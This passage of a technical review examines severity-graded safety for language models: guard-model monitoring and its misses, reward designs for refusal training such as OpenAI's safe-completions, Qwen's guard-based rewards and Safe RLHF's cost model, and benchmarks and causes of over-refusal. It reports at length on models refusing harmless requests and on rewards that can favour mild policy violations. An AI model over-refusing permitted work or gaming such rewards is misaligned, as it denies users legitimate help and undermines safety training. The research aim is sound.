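A classifier can meet a cap on false alarms and still miss many unsafe conversations. Schirmer and colleagues used Llama Guard to monitor conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. The monitor kept false alarms within the cap but caught less than 80% of the unsafe conversations. On another dataset, a monitor using a guard model trained for the task caught nearly all unsafe conversations.

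Some guarantees depend on a guard model's judgements being correct. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks a model's answer claim by claim during generation, backtracks to rewrite risky claims, and calculates an upper bound on the risk of unsafe output. It defines risk as 1 minus the probability the guard assigns to "safe". If the guard confidently mistakes an attack plan for a travel question, the plan adds almost nothing to the certified risk. The measure also has no severity tiers.

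Two other approaches don't assume that future items resemble past ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses conformal decision theory, which limits the long-run error rate by adjusting decisions as errors are found. A moderation platform often never learns of its severe misses, so the method would have little to adjust to. *Beyond Red-Teaming* tries to prove that a classifier flags every point in a region of harmful content. Such a proof would hold for any attack within that region. All three classifiers it tested on toxic text failed every version of the test.

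An operator can also use two thresholds, a lower one set from held-out severe examples to cap severe misses and a higher one set from safe examples to cap over-refusals. The guard allows items that score below the lower threshold, blocks those above the higher one and sends the rest to human reviewers. If reviewers would get more items than they can handle, the guard isn't good enough to meet both caps, and the operator can find this out before deploying it.

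## How does severity enter the training of a model that refuses?

A guard can allow an item, block it or send it to a reviewer, while the model that answers the user can refuse, answer in part or answer in full. Its possible responses to one question can therefore differ greatly in severity, as in the earlier bomb-making example. For this reason, *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) grades prompts and responses separately. One of its prompts, which asks how to write an article about carrying out a mass shooting, has severity 3 for violence, while GPT-4's one-sentence refusal has severity 0.

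Developers can shape these responses with reinforcement learning, the method used in FlexGuard's last training stage. More harmful text gets a lower reward. But a refusal and a helpful, harmless answer both have severity 0, so a model rewarded only for low severity gets no extra reward for answering. Developers also have to decide how much to lower the reward for a refusal, and that choice directly affects over-refusal.

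### OpenAI's safe-completion training

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that OpenAI used to train GPT-5. The method addresses a weakness in o3, an earlier OpenAI model that had learned to refuse. o3 gave a full answer when a user asked for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a firework material from 25 metres away, but refused when the user asked for the same information and began with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

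Safe-completion training has two stages. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses this reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score is 1 for a response that follows OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline, low-severity violation. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative. The table uses made-up scores to show how the reward works for a risky request.

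| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward | Reward if every violation scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General answer with one detail too many | 0.9 | 0.7 | **0.63** | 0 |
| General answer within the policy | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | **0.60** |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Grading violations by severity steers the model away from giving full instructions, but it can also give a mild violation the highest reward. In a possible sign of this, the safe-completion model in a controlled comparison broke the policy slightly more often than a refusal-trained one on malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think the extra violations were probably of low severity.

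The penalty also reaches its maximum at minor violations. A definite but minor violation gets a safety score of 0, the same as instructions for a biological weapon, and the reward can't go below 0. Suppose a detailed answer earns 0.9 if it is safe and 0 if it contains a severe violation, while a general answer always earns 0.6. Training then favours the detailed answer whenever the chance of a severe violation is below one third. With the cost matrix in the earlier example, a 3.8% chance was enough to justify blocking.

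OpenAI changed its policy on illegal activity at the same time. Under the old policy, the model had to refuse any prompt that asked for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, the decision depends on whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier, so the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work. The model should still refuse anyone who states a clear wish to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

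### What the new training changed

Yuan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, four times per prompt. A reasoning model graded the responses for safety and, if they were safe, for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 4.

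| Intent of the prompt | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | about the same | small gain | smaller gain |
| Dual-use (could serve good or bad ends) | better | small gain | 9 points better |
| Malicious | about the same | more than 1 point better | 10 points better |

The helpfulness results are weaker evidence about over-refusal than they seem, because the largest gain came on malicious prompts, where a refusal is usually correct. A bare refusal scores 1 on the helpfulness scale and safety advice scores 2, so a model can gain a point while still refusing. Over-refusals would show up on benign prompts, where the gain was small, but Yuan and colleagues don't report how often either model refused those prompts.

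They also graded unsafe responses on four levels of harm (negligible, low, moderate and high), but used these grades to evaluate the models, not to train them. The levels combine the worst possible harm with its likelihood. Moderate harm counts as "low" if it is unlikely and as "moderate" if it has a real chance. The published definitions overlap at the extremes. The nerve-agent instructions from the earlier example would be both "negligible", because harm is extremely unlikely, and "high", because the worst case is so severe.

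On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses had moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This share can fall just because a model adds mild failures, as the image experiments showed, but human ratings of all responses, safe and unsafe, suggest a real improvement. Reviewers compared responses to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled pair, the share of responses they considered unsafe or borderline unsafe fell by about a quarter, from 13% to 10%, and the share they considered clearly unsafe fell by a third. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30%.

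This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of graded penalties, because the safe-completion model also learned from different examples and received rewards for indirect help. A version with the same reward but a safety score of only 0 or 1 would have shown what the grading added.

### Training on a guard's verdict

Qwen used Qwen3Guard to train an answering model called Qwen3-4B-SafeRL and tried two rewards. The first gave 1 point if the guard labelled both the model's reasoning and its response "safe", and nothing otherwise. "Controversial" therefore counted the same as "unsafe". The second reward also used a score from a separate helpfulness model:

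- unsafe reasoning or response: the helpfulness score, capped at −10
- refusal: the helpfulness score, capped at −5
- anything else: the helpfulness score

The table shows results in non-thinking mode, in which the model answers without first writing out its reasoning. WildGuard and a large general-purpose Qwen model judged safety independently of Qwen3Guard.

| Training | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by the Qwen model | Refusals |
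|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-4B) | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% |
| Guard's verdict only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% |
| Verdict, helpfulness and refusal penalty | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% |

Thinking mode gave a similar pattern, with refusal rates of 95.2% for the first reward and 6.2% for the second. The two judges agree about the model that refuses nearly everything, but for the one that answers, WildGuard labels 1.9% of responses unsafe and the Qwen model labels 13.5%. Partial answers to harmful questions are harder to judge than refusals because the label depends more on the judge's threshold for what is unsafe.

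The refusal rate also doesn't measure over-refusal. The test has 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 benign ones. If the rate covers all of them, the first model refused at least 64% of the benign prompts, because harmful prompts make up only 90.5% of the total. The second model refused about 117 prompts, so its over-refusal rate could be from 0% to 56%.

The second reward doesn't distinguish between benign and harmful prompts, so it penalizes refusing to explain how to build a bomb as much as refusing a cooking question. Qwen used only harmful prompts for this training. The best response under this reward is therefore harmless text that doesn't count as a refusal, such as a discussion of why bombs are dangerous. Suppose a good answer earns 3 points, an unsafe answer loses 10 and a refusal loses 5. Training then favours trying to answer over refusing unless the chance of an unsafe answer exceeds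 about 62%.

Qwen doesn't define "unsafe" for the second reward. If it means only the guard's "unsafe" label, a controversial response keeps its full helpfulness score. If it means anything not labelled "safe", the same response gets −10 or less. Either way, controversial responses get no intermediate penalty, so both rewards reduce the three labels to two.

Training on a guard's verdict alone can make a model refuse nearly every prompt, but in *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) this happened only to the smallest model, which had half a billion parameters. Its helpfulness score fell by 34%.

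### Separate rewards for harmful and benign prompts

Several 2026 methods use different rewards for harmful and benign prompts. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives 1.5 points for a safe response to a harmful prompt. For a sensitive but acceptable prompt, it gives 0.5 points for safety and 1.0 for complying, so a refusal earns 0.5 and a safe answer earns 1.5. Taken literally, the rule also gives 1.0 to an unsafe answer that complies, which is more than a refusal earns.

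*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) scores safety, usefulness and honesty on continuous scales. For benign prompts, it takes a minimum so that a high safety score alone can't earn a high reward. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) grades how far a response to a benign prompt refuses, from 0 for fully helpful to 10 for a complete refusal. The reward is 1 minus a tenth of that grade, so a hedged answer earns more than a flat refusal.

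A graded reward can also measure compliance instead of severity. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5 for how completely a response fulfils a harmful request. The score does not depend on how serious the harm is, so a single slur and a working piece of malware both get a 5 if they are what the user asked for.

### Safe RLHF's cost model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) normally trains one reward model on people's choices between responses. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), annotators instead ranked responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labeled each response harmful or harmless. The helpfulness rankings then trained a reward model, while the harmlessness rankings and labels trained a *cost model*.

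The cost model gives each response a score C, which should be above 0 for harmful responses and below 0 for harmless ones. For a pair in which annotators judged response 1 more harmful than response 2, the loss is

−ln σ(C₁ − C₂) − ln σ(s₁ × C₁) − ln σ(s₂ × C₂)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term enforces the ranking and the other two enforce the labels. If response 1 is harmful with a cost of 2, and response 2 is harmless with a cost of −1, the terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31.

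This produces a graded scale without severity tiers, but the gap between two scores measures how predictably annotators rank one response as more harmful than the other. If one response scores 3 points higher than another, the model predicts that annotators will call it more harmful 95% of the time. Annotators might agree that bomb instructions are worse than shoplifting tips just as often as they agree that a crude insult is worse than a mild one, so the gap could be the same for both pairs.

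The answering model is then trained to maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. In practice, training subtracts λ × cost from the reward. The multiplier λ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. The average can stay below the limit even when some responses are severe failures. For example, if nine responses have a cost of −3 and one has a cost of 20, the average is −0.7, which is below a limit of 0.

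After three rounds, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on Dai and colleagues' own test prompts, and human judges also rated the model more helpful. The starting model, Alpaca-7B, was small and had little safety training. The adjustable multiplier worked better than any of seven fixed ones. When the researchers replaced the cost model with an ordinary safe/unsafe classifier and used its raw score as the cost, harmlessness improved much less. This suggests that the rankings gave the answering model useful information that the binary labels did not.

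### What PKU-SafeRLHF's severity labels added

PKU-SafeRLHF applied the same method to a dataset with three severity levels but did not use the levels in the reward. Ji and colleagues trained the cost model only on the harmful/harmless labels and the rankings. They used the severity levels to train a separate guard, which caught 94% of unsafe question-and-answer pairs and wrongly flagged 7.7% of safe ones. The guard classified only 64% of severe pairs as severe, so a platform that blocked only that level would allow the other 36%.

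The severity levels influenced which prompts the dataset contained, because Ji and colleagues gave the definitions to language models and asked for three prompts of increasing severity in each category. The cost model's scores closely followed people's safety grades, even though it was not trained on the severity levels. Rankings seem able to recover much of the order that explicit levels would provide.

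Separating the two rankings had a clearer benefit. The table shows how often the trained model's response was judged more harmless than the untrained model's.

| Starting model | One overall ranking | Separate helpfulness and harmlessness rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Later methods often use binary safety labels too. *BSO* (2026) describes a version of direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. This version adds a fixed safety margin when one response is safe and the other unsafe, so the margin is the same whether the unsafe response is an insult or a bomb recipe.

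### Do rankings make harmless answers look harmful?

Ranking two harmless answers forces the cost model to give one a higher cost. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that this can push a harmless answer above 0, into the harmful range. With k answers to a prompt, there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels (ten comparisons and five labels for five answers), so they argue the comparisons outweigh the labels.

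That count doesn't match the formula that Dai and colleagues published, which includes both answers' labels in every comparison. With five answers, each label therefore counts four times. Suppose all five answers are harmless and start with a cost of 0, where each comparison pushes with a strength of 0.5, as does a label each time it is counted. Four comparisons push up the cost of the least safe answer with a total strength of 2, and its label pushes down with the same strength. These cancel at first, but as the safer answers' costs fall, the comparisons weaken and the label pushes the cost below 0. If the label counted only once, it would push down with a strength of 0.5 and the cost would rise above 0.

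Pandit and colleagues' tests do show a serious problem, whatever its cause. They had both cost models judge 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model. The original cost model marked 94 as safe, while theirs marked 786, of which human experts confirmed 714. The original model therefore flagged at least 620 harmless responses. One of these told a writer that a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith. An answering model trained on these costs would learn to avoid alarming words instead of harmful advice.

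The result is hard to reconcile with Dai and colleagues' own tests, in which their cost models classified between 85% and 96% of responses correctly. The discrepancy may be due partly to Pandit and colleagues' data, which contains many harmless responses with sensitive words, and partly to differences in the test setup. Their replacement learns only from safe/unsafe labels and outputs the probability that a response is unsafe. This removes the forced ranking of harmless answers, but the score now measures confidence that a response is unsafe instead of roughly ordering responses by harm.

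### How researchers test for over-refusal

Most tests use harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?". XSTest, a widely used set of 450 prompts, mixes such questions with harmful ones, so a model can't score well by answering everything. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts in ten categories and a smaller set of especially hard prompts.

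*AOR-Bench* (2026) extends the idea to models that take audio input. Every model it tested refused some harmless requests. The average over-refusal rate was 66.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni. Adding a written description of the background lowered the rate for all models, so some refusals came from missing context.

The method of counting refusals can change the result. A safety classifier can't detect over-refusals, because it correctly labels the refusal of a harmless question as safe. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) therefore searches for phrases such as "I cannot", although this misses refusals that are worded differently. OR-Bench's method uses a language model to sort responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, which offer alternatives without answering the question. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts both kinds of refusal.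 By that rule, many of the redirections that OpenAI rewards for indirect helpfulness would count as over-refusals if the prompt was harmless.

### What causes over-refusal?

Refusal training can teach a model to refuse the harmless parts of harmful requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, removed the harmful content from their training prompts and kept everything else. A prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. An uncensored Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of these cleaned prompts before refusal training and 71.4% afterwards, even though the training also included ordinary harmless examples. When the researchers rewrote the prompts to resemble the originals less, the rate fell to 45.4%.

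They then replaced about 22,000 general harmless training examples with 248 of the cleaned prompts. The table shows the results for supervised training and for reinforcement learning with a simple rule-based reward.

| | Before training | Supervised: general examples | Supervised: matched examples | Reinforcement: general examples | Reinforcement: matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused school maths problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
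| Refused general requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| Refused hard OR-Bench prompts | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% | 98.5% | 57.1% |
| Did not refuse harmful prompts (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% | 8.2% | 25.3% |

The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal, though the model still refused more than half of the hard OR-Bench prompts. It also refused fewer harmful prompts, and in the reinforcement learning test the share it didn't refuse tripled. That increase may overstate the danger, because Xue and colleagues checked only for refusal phrases and therefore counted harmless partial answers as successful attacks.

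Other over-refusals come from the context. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) placed examples of earlier refusals before ordinary agent tasks. After 20 such examples, Llama 3.1 8B refused 14.8% of the tasks, up from none at the start, while Qwen3-30B refused 0.8%. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that telling small models about a user's legal authority made them refuse more often, perhaps because people also make such claims when trying to get around safety rules.

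Guards that judge only the prompt can add over-refusals. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, point out that a model may answer a risky prompt with a refusal or a warning, which doesn't need blocking. They train a small classifier on the answering model's internal state to predict whether the response will be harmful.

Teaching a model to reason about the user's intent before it answers helps only partly, according to *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026). Many ambiguous prompts have both a harmless and a harmful reading. The paper's method trains the model to think through the harmful reading rather than stop at it, and still give a safe answer.

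### Do graded penalties help beyond better benign data?

Graded penalties could reduce over-refusal even though they apply only to harmful text. Suppose a useful answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and the model's answer has a 20% chance of breaking the policy. If every violation loses 10 points, answering earns an average of 0.8 − 2.0 = −1.2, so training favours a refusal. If minor violations lose only 1 point, answering a prompt with a minor risk earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while answering one with a severe risk still earns −1.2. The model can then learn to answer the first prompt and refuse the second, if it can tell the two kinds of risk apart.

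The experiments so far support this only indirectly. Training with Safe RLHF's ranked costs reduced harm more than training with a binary classifier's score, and OpenAI's safe-completion training reduced clearly unsafe responses more than unsafe responses overall. Neither result shows that grading the penalty by severity lowers the rate at which a model refuses harmless prompts. Training on matched benign examples has a large measured effect on that rate, even when the reward ignores severity.

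No published experiment seems to have varied both the penalties and the benign examples used in training. A useful one would train four versions of a model, pairing flat or graded penalties with general or matched benign examples. It would have to grade the harm in each response, because counting refusal phrases would treat a harmless partial answer as a severe failure.
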